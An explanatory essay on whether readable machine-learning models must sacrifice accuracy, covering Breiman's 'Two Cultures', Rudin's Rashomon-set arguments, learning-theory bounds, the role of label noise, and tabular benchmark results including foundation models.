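# Whether interpretability of large machine-learning models is at odds with their predictive power

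## What the claim is and what it takes to test it

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. The resulting rule, called a model, takes in facts about a case, such as a patient's blood test results, and produces a prediction, such as the patient's chance of survival. A model's predictive power is how accurately it predicts cases it was not trained on. Its interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how it produces its outputs, well enough to predict or check them. Since at least 2001, statisticians and computer scientists have argued that a model can have a lot of either only by giving up some of the other.

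The claim that interpretability is at odds with predictive power can mean any of three things. The first is that models people can read, such as short lists of rules, predict worse than models they can't read. The second is that nobody can understand a strong model once it has been trained, whatever tools they use. The third is that training a model to be understandable makes its predictions worse. Writers often treat these as a single claim, but one can be true while the others are false. Even if researchers could understand every large network, rule lists might still predict worse than networks. And if a rule list predicted as well as a network on hospital records, the network behind a chatbot might still be impossible to understand.

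### How a model learns

Suppose a bank wants to use borrowers' income and debt, in tens of thousands of dollars, to predict which of them will default. These input variables are the model's features. A very small neural network might have two neurons, each of which multiplies the features by weights, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. One neuron computes debt minus income, and the other computes half the debt plus half the income, minus 2. For a borrower with a debt of 3 and an income of 2, the neurons produce 1 and 0.5. An output step combines these values into a predicted default risk of 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

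The weights and constants are the model's nine parameters, and training adjusts them. If this borrower did default, the right answer was 1, so the prediction missed by 0.4. Squaring the miss gives the loss, 0.16, which training tries to minimise. Calculus gives the direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss. For instance, raising the weight of 0.6 to 0.68 lifts the prediction to 0.68 and cuts the loss to about 0.10. A computer repeats such steps over thousands of borrowers, moving all nine parameters at once, until the average loss stops falling. Since a model with enough parameters can memorise its examples, researchers keep some cases out of training as a test set and count the errors there.

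The two neurons form a layer. Larger networks stack many layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The networks behind chatbots have billions of parameters, and their loss measures how badly they predict the next token (a word or piece of a word).

Even the bank's toy network shows where trouble might start. One neuron has an obvious meaning, the amount by which debt exceeds income. (Researchers also use "feature" to mean a property like this that a network represents internally.) The other neuron adds half the debt to half the income and subtracts $20,000, which gives a quantity bankers have no word for.

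A large machine-learning model may differ from older scientific models only in size. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, treat both Newton's laws and neural networks as functions whose parameters come from measurements. They describe the trade-off as one between interpretability and expressivity, the range of functions that a model's form can represent. This is more careful than the usual claim that interpretability trades off against predictive power, because a wider range of functions improves predictions only when the task requires it.

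### Readable models and explanations after the fact

An inherently interpretable model is one that a person can understand by reading the model itself. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a complete example, which an algorithm derived from criminal records in Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, the model is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts that uses more than 130 factors.

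The comparison is a weak test of whether readable models predict worse. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret. Experts designed it by hand, without machine learning, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could read it if its owner published it. The claim at issue concerns models that would stay opaque even if their owners published every parameter.

For those models, the usual recourse is a post-hoc explanation, an account of the trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces. One such method fits a simple linear formula that imitates the model near a single case. Another, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes the advantage that the model keeps all its predictive performance. If post-hoc explanations were good enough, a person could use the strongest model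 and still understand it.

The difficulty is faithfulness, or how closely the explanation matches what the model computes. Rudin describes a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, without using race. Both features correlate with race in her data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model works. She also shows that saliency maps explaining two different labels for one photograph, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", look essentially the same.

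She also argues more generally that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. This rules out a simple, complete and exact explanation of a model that is not simple. A partial explanation could still be good enough to check one behaviour, and for many purposes that may be what a user needs.

### What counts as understanding a model

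"Readable" is itself a loose word. Lipton separates three senses of transparency, and a model can have one without the others.

Simulatability means that a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. A person could do this for the three-rule arrest model and, working by hand, for the bank's network. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton points out that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree, which sorts cases through a long branching series of questions, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

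Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. The bank's network only partly meets this standard, because one of its neurons has no meaning we can name. Even linear models, which add up weighted features, can have misleading weights. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

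Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Deep networks, which have many layers, had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote.

Which of two models counts as more interpretable can depend on the sense of the word. Linear models have the better claim to algorithmic transparency, but to approach a deep network's accuracy they often need inputs that engineers have combined and transformed so heavily that nobody can say what each one means. Lipton therefore asks anyone who makes an assertion about interpretability to define the term first. Some recent work does so. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares readable models, limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can still simulate them.

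A readable form does not guarantee understanding either. *No silver bullet* argues that the reasons people read off a decision tree by eye can be correct but highly redundant, because a path through the tree may test many features that make no difference to the prediction. It proposes computing explanations even for models considered interpretable.

### How the claim arose, and who denies it

The best-known statement of the conflict is Breiman's "Two Cultures" (2001). "Two Cultures" contrasts statisticians who assume a simple formula for how nature produces data with researchers who treat nature as a black box and judge a model by its predictions. Breiman, himself a statistician, sided with the second group. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. His preferred method, random forests, combines the votes of a hundred or so trees, each grown with some randomness.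 He gave it an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. In his tests, a forest cut a single tree's error from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter-recognition task, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes data set.

Such results led him to what he called the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler is better. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he wrote, and "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors."

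Breiman thought complex models could provide knowledge as well as accuracy. The goal, he wrote, "is not interpretability, but accurate information". His example was a set of records on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Logistic regression, the readable formula that doctors favoured, made errors on 17.4% of test cases, compared with 20.6% for guessing that everyone survives. Its weights pointed to variables 7 and 11 as the important ones, but a regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than guessing. A random forest reduced the error rate to 12.3%. Breiman scrambled one variable at a time, measured how much the forest's errors rose, and found that variables 12 and 17 mattered most. A forest using either one alone had an error rate of only 14.3%. Breiman's paper, the founding text of the trade-off, therefore claims that readable models predict worse, but also gives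 evidence that users can learn from an accurate complex model which variables matter. The data set is small, however, and ranking the variables does not explain every step the forest takes.

Bruce Hoadley, a commentator who built credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, objected at once. He reported that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Rudin (2025) recounts the exchange in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Breiman replied that the scorecard was an exception, but Rudin thinks it was the norm.

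In 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, illustrated the trade-off with a chart in its call for proposals for a programme on explainable AI. The chart plotted learning performance against explainability, with deep learning high on performance and low on explainability, and decision trees the other way round. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, write that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between the two, and call the graph "notional". Rudin objected that no data generated the figure and that neither axis has units. She also doubted that any fair experiment could produce it, since it would mean comparing a tree-growing algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

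DARPA's researchers later measured explanations in user studies with about 12,700 participants, which is unusual. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 126 (0.7%) had validated their methods with people. Most statements about the trade-off are therefore based on measurements of accuracy but guesses about interpretability.

Some of the programme's results did not fit its own chart. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* reports a technique that uses explanation algorithms to check whether an image classifier is relying on the right parts of a picture, and to correct it if not. Accuracy on a set of bird photographs rose from 82.3% to 85.0%, with smaller gains for dogs and aircraft. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that models can be explained without reducing their accuracy. But the technique does not make the classifier easier to read, so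 the gains are little evidence of how training for readability would affect accuracy.

Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a "myth", partly because many different models often fit the same data with nearly equal accuracy, and some of them are likely to be readable. Her argument is chiefly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, and she grants that very complex networks now dominate vision and language. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, by contrast, holds that many interesting problems cannot be modelled adequately in a readable form. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, still describe the existence of the trade-off as contentious.

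### What "fundamentally" has to mean

A conflict is fundamental only if better methods, more data or more computing could not remove it. Breiman's comparison of trees with forests shows why that is hard to establish. His trees came from CART, an algorithm that chooses splits by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. As Rudin objects, Breiman treated CART's performance as the performance of decision trees in general. Computers can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, and such trees may have existed for some datasets where CART failed to find them.

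A little arithmetic separates the two things. Take the lowest error that any readable model could reach on a task, and subtract the lowest error that any model at all could reach. Call the result the true gap. It can never be negative, because the readable models are among the models. An experiment measures something else:

observed gap = true gap + shortfall of the readable model − shortfall of the unrestricted model

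Each shortfall is the difference in error rate between the model that training found and the best one of its kind. Suppose a rule list gets 12% of cases wrong and the best possible rule list would get 9% wrong, while a network gets 8% wrong and the best possible model would get 7% wrong. The observed gap is 4 percentage points and the true gap is 2. A better search for rule lists would narrow the observed gap, but more data might widen it again by helping the network more. The fundamental claim is that the true gap is large on tasks people care about, which a single comparison of two algorithms can't show.

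The arithmetic also holds only if the data stay fixed, and in practice they may not. Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City from messy records, some dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains, which a comparison on fixed data cannot measure, came when people could interpret the results, notice faults in the data and reprocess the data.

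"Fundamentally" sets a different standard for the claim that nobody can understand a strong model after training. It has to mean that no method of analysis, however much computing it used, could give a person an account good enough to predict or check the model's outputs. Failure with present tools is weak evidence for that. Superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by making features share neurons, is one known obstacle, but it is also weak evidence unless someone can show that no tool could separate the features.

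The claim about training can be expressed as the amount of accuracy given up for a simpler model. Rudin's algorithms minimise the share of training cases the model gets wrong plus a penalty, λ times the model's size. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm gives up to one percentage point of training accuracy for each rule it removes. Such a penalty can never reduce the lowest achievable error on the training data, but it sometimes reduces error on new cases, because a smaller model has less room to memorise chance patterns in the data. A fair test therefore compares the errors of an understandable model and an unrestricted one on unseen cases, with equal effort spent on training both. If the understandable model's loss of accuracy is fundamental, it would remain under every possible penalty and training method.

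## When limiting a model to readable forms costs accuracy

A bank that insists on a readable model rules out most of the models it could have trained. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well rules learned from a sample work on new cases, has general results on how such a restriction affects the error rate. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) apply those results to the supposed trade-off in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They leave interpretability undefined and assume only that somebody can sort a class of models, meaning all those a training method could produce, into readable and unreadable ones. They then compare choosing from the whole class with choosing from the readable models alone.

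The readable models might be decision trees below a certain depth, or image classifiers that rely on parts of the picture that human annotators find sensible. The results hold for any subset of models, provided nobody uses the training data to choose it. The approach ignores degrees of readability and disagreements between readers.

### Best achievable error and the penalty for limited data

The error rate of a trained model on new cases has two parts:

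error = lowest error that any model in the class can reach + penalty for choosing with limited data

Dziugaite and colleagues call the lowest error a class of models can reach its approximation error. Restricting the class raises this error by the true gap between readable and unrestricted models, which may be zero. Estimation error is the added error from matching chance patterns in the training sample. It tends to be larger for a flexible class, which can match more of them.

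A standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a class of models can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that predict default if a borrower's debt exceeds some amount has a VC dimension of 1. These rules can label a single borrower either way, but given two borrowers with different debts, none of them predicts default for the smaller debt and repayment for the larger one. A class with a VC dimension of 1,000 can fit some group of 1,000 borrowers perfectly whichever of them defaulted, so a perfect fit to that group is no evidence that the model will work on the next borrower. For a class with VC dimension d and m training examples, the penalty is, with high probability, at most roughly proportional to √(d/m).

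In an invented example, the best model in a large class has an error rate of 10%, and the best readable model has one of 12%. Learning from only 500 training examples adds 6 percentage points of error for the large class and 2 for the readable class. Both additions shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

| Training examples | Large class | Readable class |
|---|---|---|
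| 500 | 10% + 6 = 16% | 12% + 2 = 14% |
| 2,000 | 10% + 3 = 13% | 12% + 1 = 13% |
| 50,000 | 10% + 0.6 = 10.6% | 12% + 0.2 = 12.2% |

With 500 examples, restricting the model to readable forms improves accuracy by 2 points. With 2,000 it makes no difference, and with 50,000 it lowers accuracy by 1.6 points. Researchers who tested the same two classes of model on small and large samples could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right. Dziugaite and colleagues reconcile the conflicting reports in the literature this way. With unlimited data, only the 2-point difference in best achievable error would remain, so only that part of the loss is fundamental. If the best readable model for a task were as accurate as the best model of any kind, the restriction would not reduce accuracy with any amount of data.

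The formula for the penalty gives an upper limit, and modern networks often do far better than it implies. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) point out in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* that engineers build networks complex enough to make no errors on their training data, and then try to work out why they still predict well on new cases. A large class of models need not have a large penalty, and nobody can calculate from the VC dimension alone how much data it needs to predict better than a readable class.

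### Readable models that are hard to find

All this assumes that training finds the model with the fewest training errors, which can take an impractical amount of computing. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which restricting the form of the model leaves the best achievable error unchanged but makes learning infeasible. Suppose a hospital records 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, and a disease is present exactly when a patient meets every condition on at least one of three lists, such as "fever, cough and no rash". A person could easily read the three lists, but if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, no algorithm can reliably find such lists from examples in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of facts.

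An algorithm can quickly learn the same rule in another form. If we take one condition from each list, every sick patient must meet at least one of the three. The rule is therefore equivalent to requiring that a patient meet at least one condition in every such triple. With 20 facts there are 40 possible conditions, since each fact can be present or absent, and 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 possible triples. The algorithm starts with all of them and removes any triple in which some sick patient meets none of the conditions. The remaining triples can predict as well as the lists, but there may be thousands of them, and learning them requires data from more patients. A hospital with limited computing time would find that the unreadable model predicted better, although an equally accurate readable one existed.

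Finding the best small decision tree or scorecard is also hard in general. Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that practitioners have little reason to search when they have no assurance of finding anything. They ask whether one could know that an accurate readable model exists before looking for it.

### What a large Rashomon set implies

Their answer relies on the Rashomon set, which contains all the models in a class whose error is close to the best achievable in that class. Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four people give different accounts of the same murder. Formally, for a class F and a tolerance θ,

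Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where L(f) is the average loss of the model f on the training data, and f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. If the best model gets 10% of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that gets at most 11% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to the set.

If readable models were a random sample of the class, even a tiny ratio of good models would make it likely that at least one readable model is good. Suppose that 0.0053% of the models in the class are good and 100,000 are readable. The chance that none of the readable models is good is 0.999947^100,000, or about 0.5%. Semenova and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the best readable model would then come within the tolerance of the best model in the whole class, give or take a sampling error that shrinks as the data grow.

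The paper acknowledges that readable models are not a random sample. A more realistic theorem sets two other conditions. The loss must change smoothly, so that models with similar outputs have similar losses, and every model in the Rashomon set must have a readable model within distance δ. If 50 separate balls of radius δ fit inside the set, each contains a readable model, so there are at least 50 accurate readable models.

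The nearness condition alone implies that the best complex model has a readable neighbour within distance δ. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, that neighbour's loss is at most K × δ higher. When readable models are too sparse for this bound to be useful, a large Rashomon set helps because a neighbour can be further away and still be accurate. But even a large Rashomon set doesn't help if the readable class has no members near the good models.

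In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin, Zhong and colleagues consider the condition reasonable for tabular data. Shallow trees can approximate deeper ones, and any boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many trees, is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But that tree may be too deep to read, so the equivalence does not establish that a readable tree can closely approximate the boosted model.

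Semenova, Rudin and Parr looked for the effect in 38 public data sets. They ran five algorithms on each, including logistic regression, CART and random forests. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 decision trees for each split of the data, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Where the ratio was largest, the five algorithms' training results differed by no more than about 5 points. This suggests an easy check before searching for a readable model. If very different algorithms score about the same, the search is probably worthwhile.

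The measurements give the theory less support. Even the "large" ratios were around 10⁻³⁷%, so if readable models were a random sample, a class would need about 5 × 10³⁹ of them before one was likely to be good. A tolerance of 5 points is also generous, since it exceeds the forest's whole advantage over a single tree on Breiman's diabetes data.

### Credit scores and better trees

The credit-scoring company FICO released a data set for a 2018 competition in explaining black boxes. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers thought that no readable model could be accurate on it. Seven kinds of model, including logistic regression and an eight-layer neural network, predicted loan defaults with accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%. A readable model that combines several small scorecards was the most accurate, and the random forest was the least. Each figure varied by about 2 points between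 test samples, so the exact ranking means little. A decision tree with only seven leaves, or end points, reached about 72%. An algorithm that optimises the whole tree found it in 8.1 seconds.

These models reach similar accuracy in different ways. Scrambling one summary measure of credit risk raised the boosted trees' loss by 18%, but logistic regression's by only 2%. Breiman argued that an accurate forest can show researchers which variables matter. The FICO results weaken that argument, because an equally accurate model may rely on other variables.

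In a 2001 reply to Breiman, the credit scorer Hoadley reported that all his models with between 27 and 36 characteristics of borrowers had performed equally well on the test sample. He then tried small adjustments for overlapping groups of borrowers, to capture interactions between features, but "nothing improved the test sample performance". The scorecard he was adjusting, which he came to call the Fat Scorecard, had beaten the company's neural network. Rudin interprets these results as exactly what Rashomon theory would predict two decades later. One company's experience with one data set cannot show that this is the norm, though the later FICO results also suggest that it is.

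Rudin also thinks that Breiman found a conflict because he counted only linear models and CART trees as simple. The risk that someone will reoffend falls with age and then levels off. A linear model has to change the risk by the same amount for each year of age, but a generalised additive model can represent the levelling off because it gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. Rudin counts such models as simple if they fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. Counting them as readable reduces the lowest error a readable model can achieve, so whether a trade-off exists depends partly on how much complexity people will call readable.

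Better search can also help. According to Rudin and colleagues, CART rarely produces a tree that belongs to the Rashomon set, even when researchers rerun it many times on different subsamples. Yet *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, by Boner, Chen and colleagues, lists eight data sets on reoffending and credit default for which trees with 4 to 10 leaves match the accuracy of black boxes.

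Optimising a tree does not always improve it much, however. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, trained trees that can pass difficult cases to a black box. They compared a near-exact search for the best tree with two methods based on CART. Over 15 data sets, the three methods' error rates were within 0.60 percentage points of each other on average. On several small data sets the differences reached 10.9 points, but no method was consistently ahead. Passing on difficult cases makes up for some of a poor tree's mistakes, so this is a milder test than requiring the tree to decide every case. Still, the result suggests that CART's shortcuts explain only some of the gaps researchers have observed.

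### How noise favours readable models

Rudin and her collaborators attribute large Rashomon sets mainly to noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes that the features do not determine. Two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes because one loses a job.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how noise could lead to readable models. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from case to case, so training error becomes a poorer guide to error on new cases. An analyst who tests models on held-out data notices the problem and switches to a simpler class. The share of models that are close to the best, called the Rashomon ratio, is larger in a simpler class, because the number of bad models grows faster than the number of good ones as a class becomes more complex. Consistent with this account, the best tree depth on held-out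 data fell when the researchers added noise to four data sets. Across 14 data sets, the Rashomon ratio fell as they allowed trees to grow from one level to seven.

Suppose that noise in the invented example flips 20% of the outcomes, picked at random, from default to repayment or the other way round. A model is now wrong if it was right and the outcome flipped, or if it was wrong and the outcome stayed the same, so an error rate of e becomes 0.2 + 0.6e. The lowest achievable error rises from 10% to 26% overall and from 12% to 27.2% among readable models, which shrinks the gap from 2 points to 1.2. With a tolerance of 1.5 points, the noise moves the best readable model from outside the Rashomon set to inside it.

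The penalties also grow. If they rise in proportion to the standard deviation of the loss, as the main term in the researchers' formula suggests, the penalties at 500 examples increase from 6 and 2 points to roughly 9 and 3. The large class then needs about 12,000 examples to match the readable one, instead of 2,000.

Noise makes the gap smaller and harder to exploit but does not remove it. With unlimited data, the large class would still be ahead by 1.2 points. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Scallan (2026) quotes Rudin on why black boxes have no advantage in lending, criminal justice and much of healthcare: the data are so noisy that "statistically, they can't support that level of complexity". The level of complexity that data can support also depends on the size of the dataset. A lender's records of 50 million borrowers might support a more complex model than a hospital's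 records of 500 patients.

The real difference in accuracy also depends on the source of the noise. If borrowers default partly by chance, the difference is 1.2 points. But if the flipped outcomes are clerical mistakes, the model from the large class is right 2 points more often, and the test data understate its advantage. Semenova, Chen and colleagues cite estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real data sets are noisy, and they suspect that clerical errors account for some of this.

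They also tested the link between noise and the Rashomon set directly, by flipping up to a quarter of the labels in 12 data sets. On average, this increased the number of small trees with close to the best accuracy. Their proofs cover particular cases, such as ridge regression (a linear model that penalises large weights) with noise in the features. They concede that the general connection is "mostly supported by experiments".

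### Where outcomes contain little noise

Rudin limits her argument to noisy problems. She treats computer vision and language as noise-free and grants that complex networks perform better there. A photograph of a chair, for example, always shows a chair, so its correct label isn't random. Rudin and colleagues add that when a complicated function generates the labels without noise, the Rashomon set (the models whose accuracy is close to the best achievable) can be extremely small, which makes it less likely to include a readable model.

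Complex models also need less data when there is little noise. According to Dziugaite and colleagues, when a class contains a nearly perfect model, the penalty can shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples. Going from 500 examples to 50,000 would then cut a 6-point penalty to 0.06 points instead of 0.6. A readable class whose best model makes many errors would not benefit from this faster rate in the same way.

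The amount of noise alone does not determine whether limiting a model to readable forms reduces accuracy. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has almost no label noise, yet nearly every method does well on it. Rudin and colleagues attribute this to the large distances between different digits in feature space, which let many different models separate them.

Language is harder to fit into Rudin's division. Judging whether a film review is favourable may be nearly noise-free, but predicting the next token is noisy because most sentences can continue in several ways. Large networks still predict the next token better than simple models do, so noise alone does not determine whether simple models can match them. The two parts of the error explain this better. The patterns in text are so complex that small readable models have a high approximation error, and there is enough text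 to keep the large networks' penalty low.

The distinction between noisy and noise-free problems also affects post-hoc explanations. When someone trains a readable model to imitate a black box, the labels are the black box's outputs. These contain no noise, even if the original data did, because a trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same input. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between how simple the imitation is and how closely it matches the black box. A bank might be able to replace its neural network with a seven-leaf tree without losing accuracy, even if no seven-leaf tree closely reproduces the network's outputs.

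## Measured accuracy gaps on tables, text and images

How much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model is an empirical question. In the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and her co-authors called it "absolutely magical" that so many real data sets have simple and accurate models. Most of the evidence for and against this comes from tables, where one family of readable models is close in accuracy to less readable ones.

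### Additive models and boosting machines

That family is the generalised additive model, which has a separate curve for each feature. To score the bank's borrower, an additive model might start from a constant of −3.0, then add the debt curve's value at $30,000, say 0.9, and the income curve's value at $20,000, say 0.6. The total of −1.5 is the logarithm of the odds of default, which corresponds to a risk of 18%. A loan officer can see what each feature contributed, and an expert can spot a curve that makes no sense, as happened with a model of pneumonia risk.

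The explainable boosting machine is a modern way to fit the curves. It grows a tiny decision tree on debt alone, then one on income alone that corrects a little of the error the first tree left. It cycles through the features thousands of times. Adding up all the debt trees gives one debt curve, made of small steps. The algorithm then looks for pairs of features whose combined effect would reduce the remaining error, and adds a grid of values for each pair. If high debt is especially risky at low incomes, the grid might add another 0.3 for this borrower, raising the risk to 23%.

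Ordinary boosted trees, such as CatBoost and XGBoost, also correct errors one tree at a time, but each tree can branch on many features, so nobody can reduce the trees to a separate curve for each feature. Greenwell points out in *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package* that an explainable boosting machine's explanation is exact, because the curves are the model. That explanation can still be long, since a table with 100 features yields 100 curves and has 4,950 possible pairs of features.

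### Readable models against boosted trees

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tables. They tuned all of them, in 68,500 runs, and concluded that tables show "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. This rules out the idea that only black boxes can be accurate, but readable models could still be slightly worse on average.

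*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers far more tables, 137 with a numerical target (regression) and 79 with a yes-or-no label (classification). It compares 16 readable methods but no opaque ones, so it cannot measure the gap itself. It does show how much accuracy varies among readable models. In regression, boosting machines ranked first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Linear models and decision trees were in the last group. In classification, boosting machines had a slight lead and most of the other methods overlapped. Using a linear model to represent all readable models therefore exaggerates the gap, especially in regression.

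The same experiments tested trees that an algorithm had optimised as a whole. On these tables, the optimised trees were much smaller than trees grown by the usual shortcuts, and so easier to read, but they were slightly less accurate and took up to a hundred times as long to find.

*TabArena*, a continually updated benchmark, shows a real accuracy gap. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier research and kept 51, discarding duplicates, artificial data and tables that were never real prediction tasks. They tried up to 200 settings per method on each table. The boosting machine's own developers chose its range of settings, so it was not carelessly tuned.

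TabArena ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A 400-point lead means a method should win on about 10 tables for each one it loses. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratings as of autumn 2026. The last column below converts them into expected wins against the boosting machine.

| Method | Elo, all 51 tables | Elo, 13 regression tables | Expected wins against boosting machine, all tables |
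|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 2,395 | 98% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 2,144 | 97% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 1,521 | 70% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 1,150 | – |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 1,183 | 39% |
| Linear model | 988 | 435 | 18% |

Foundation models aside, the readable model performs worse than CatBoost on about seven in ten tables. Overall, it performs slightly better than random forest, which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction, but their margins of error overlap.

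Elo reflects how often a method wins, but not by how much. To show the size of the gaps, Cheng and colleagues list how much lower the best method's error was than each other method's, averaged over the tables. The figure is 20.6% for the boosting machine and 16.7% for CatBoost, which implies that CatBoost's error is roughly 5% lower than the boosting machine's. For yes-or-no tasks, TabArena measures error as one minus the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If the boosting machine had an AUC of 0.900, an error 5% lower would mean an AUC of 0.905. Many banks and hospitals would accept that loss of accuracy in return for a model they could check.

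The accuracy gap is larger in regression. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence for state-of-the-art claims, separately analyses TabArena's 30 binary classification tables, 8 multiclass tables and 13 regression tables. Among the 99 entries, the boosting machine's average rank was 30 places below CatBoost's on the regression tables but only about 10 places below on the classification tables. The regression result is uncertain because it rests on only 13 tables, and the margin of error on the boosting machine's regression rating extends nearly 190 points downwards. Still, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also found that the choice of method mattered more in regression. A classifier only has to put cases on the right side of a boundary, or in the right order, while a regression model has to predict the right amount.

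TabArena's figures may overstate how well the readable boosting machine performs. Its best entry averages many tuned versions of the model, and the benchmark does not measure whether a person could still read the result. With default settings, the boosting machine has a rating of 1,192.

### Foundation models reopen the gap

Until recently, the strongest opaque models for tables learned each table from scratch, as the readable ones do. Tabular foundation models are trained in advance and then applied to new tables. TabPFN, the first well-known one, is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. Its developers trained it on millions of artificial tables. For each table, a program invents a random system of causes and effects, generates rows from it and hides some of the labels. Training adjusts the network until it predicts the hidden labels well. To use the model, a bank enters its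 whole table of past borrowers along with the new applicant, and the network makes a prediction in one pass without changing its parameters.

When Erickson and colleagues launched TabArena in 2025, such models led on small tables, but many could not handle large ones. By autumn 2026 they held at least the top 19 places on the full leaderboard. The readable model's deficit had grown from 146 points against CatBoost to 703 against Kumo-Tabular. Kumo-Tabular's error is roughly 17% lower than the readable model's, which is equivalent to raising an AUC of 0.900 to about 0.917.

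Cheng and colleagues' model, TabAbax, has a rating of 1,676, which implies that it should beat the boosting machine on 92% of tables. Some foundation models train on real data and may have seen the benchmark's tables, but TabAbax trained only on artificial tables, so its lead cannot come from having seen them in training. Developers may still have tuned their designs to suit TabArena, which would inflate the lead somewhat.

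This changes two arguments for readable models. The first is that small samples favour them, because a large class of models fits chance patterns. A foundation model is less prone to this because it has already learned from artificial tables which patterns are likely to hold up, and these models first took the lead on small tables. The second argument is that when different kinds of model score about the same, noise has left nothing more to predict. That was the natural explanation when seven kinds scored within about four points of each other on FICO's loan data, and it may still be true of loans. But a tie among older methods could also mean that they all missed the same thing.

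### The price of an inspectable foundation model

In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) tried to make the tabular foundation model TabICL interpretable. Their version, KernelICL, replaces the network's last step with a weighted average of the labels in the training table. For example, if the weight is split equally among five past borrowers, two of whom defaulted, the predicted risk of default is 40%, and a loan officer can look up those five files.

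The weights may instead be spread over thousands of borrowers. To measure this, the researchers use perplexity, the exponential of the entropy of the weights:

perplexity = exp(−Σ wᵢ log wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight on training example i. Equal weights on five examples give a perplexity of 5, so perplexity is an effective count of the examples a person would have to examine. Dividing it by the size of the table gives that count as a share of the table. The results are averages over 55 classification tables.

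| Version | Accuracy | Effective share of examples to examine |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, average of 32 passes | 83.33% | cannot be inspected this way |
| TabICL, single pass | 83.05% | cannot be inspected this way |
| KernelICL, number of neighbours tuned for accuracy | 82.79% | 11.89% |
| KernelICL, five nearest neighbours | 81.28% | 0.28% |

The researchers conclude that inspectability has a negligible effect on accuracy, and the tuned version loses only about half a percentage point. But 11.89% of a 10,000-row table is nearly 1,200 examples, too many for a person to read when checking one loan. The five-neighbour version, which a person could realistically check, is about 2 percentage points less accurate than TabICL at its best.

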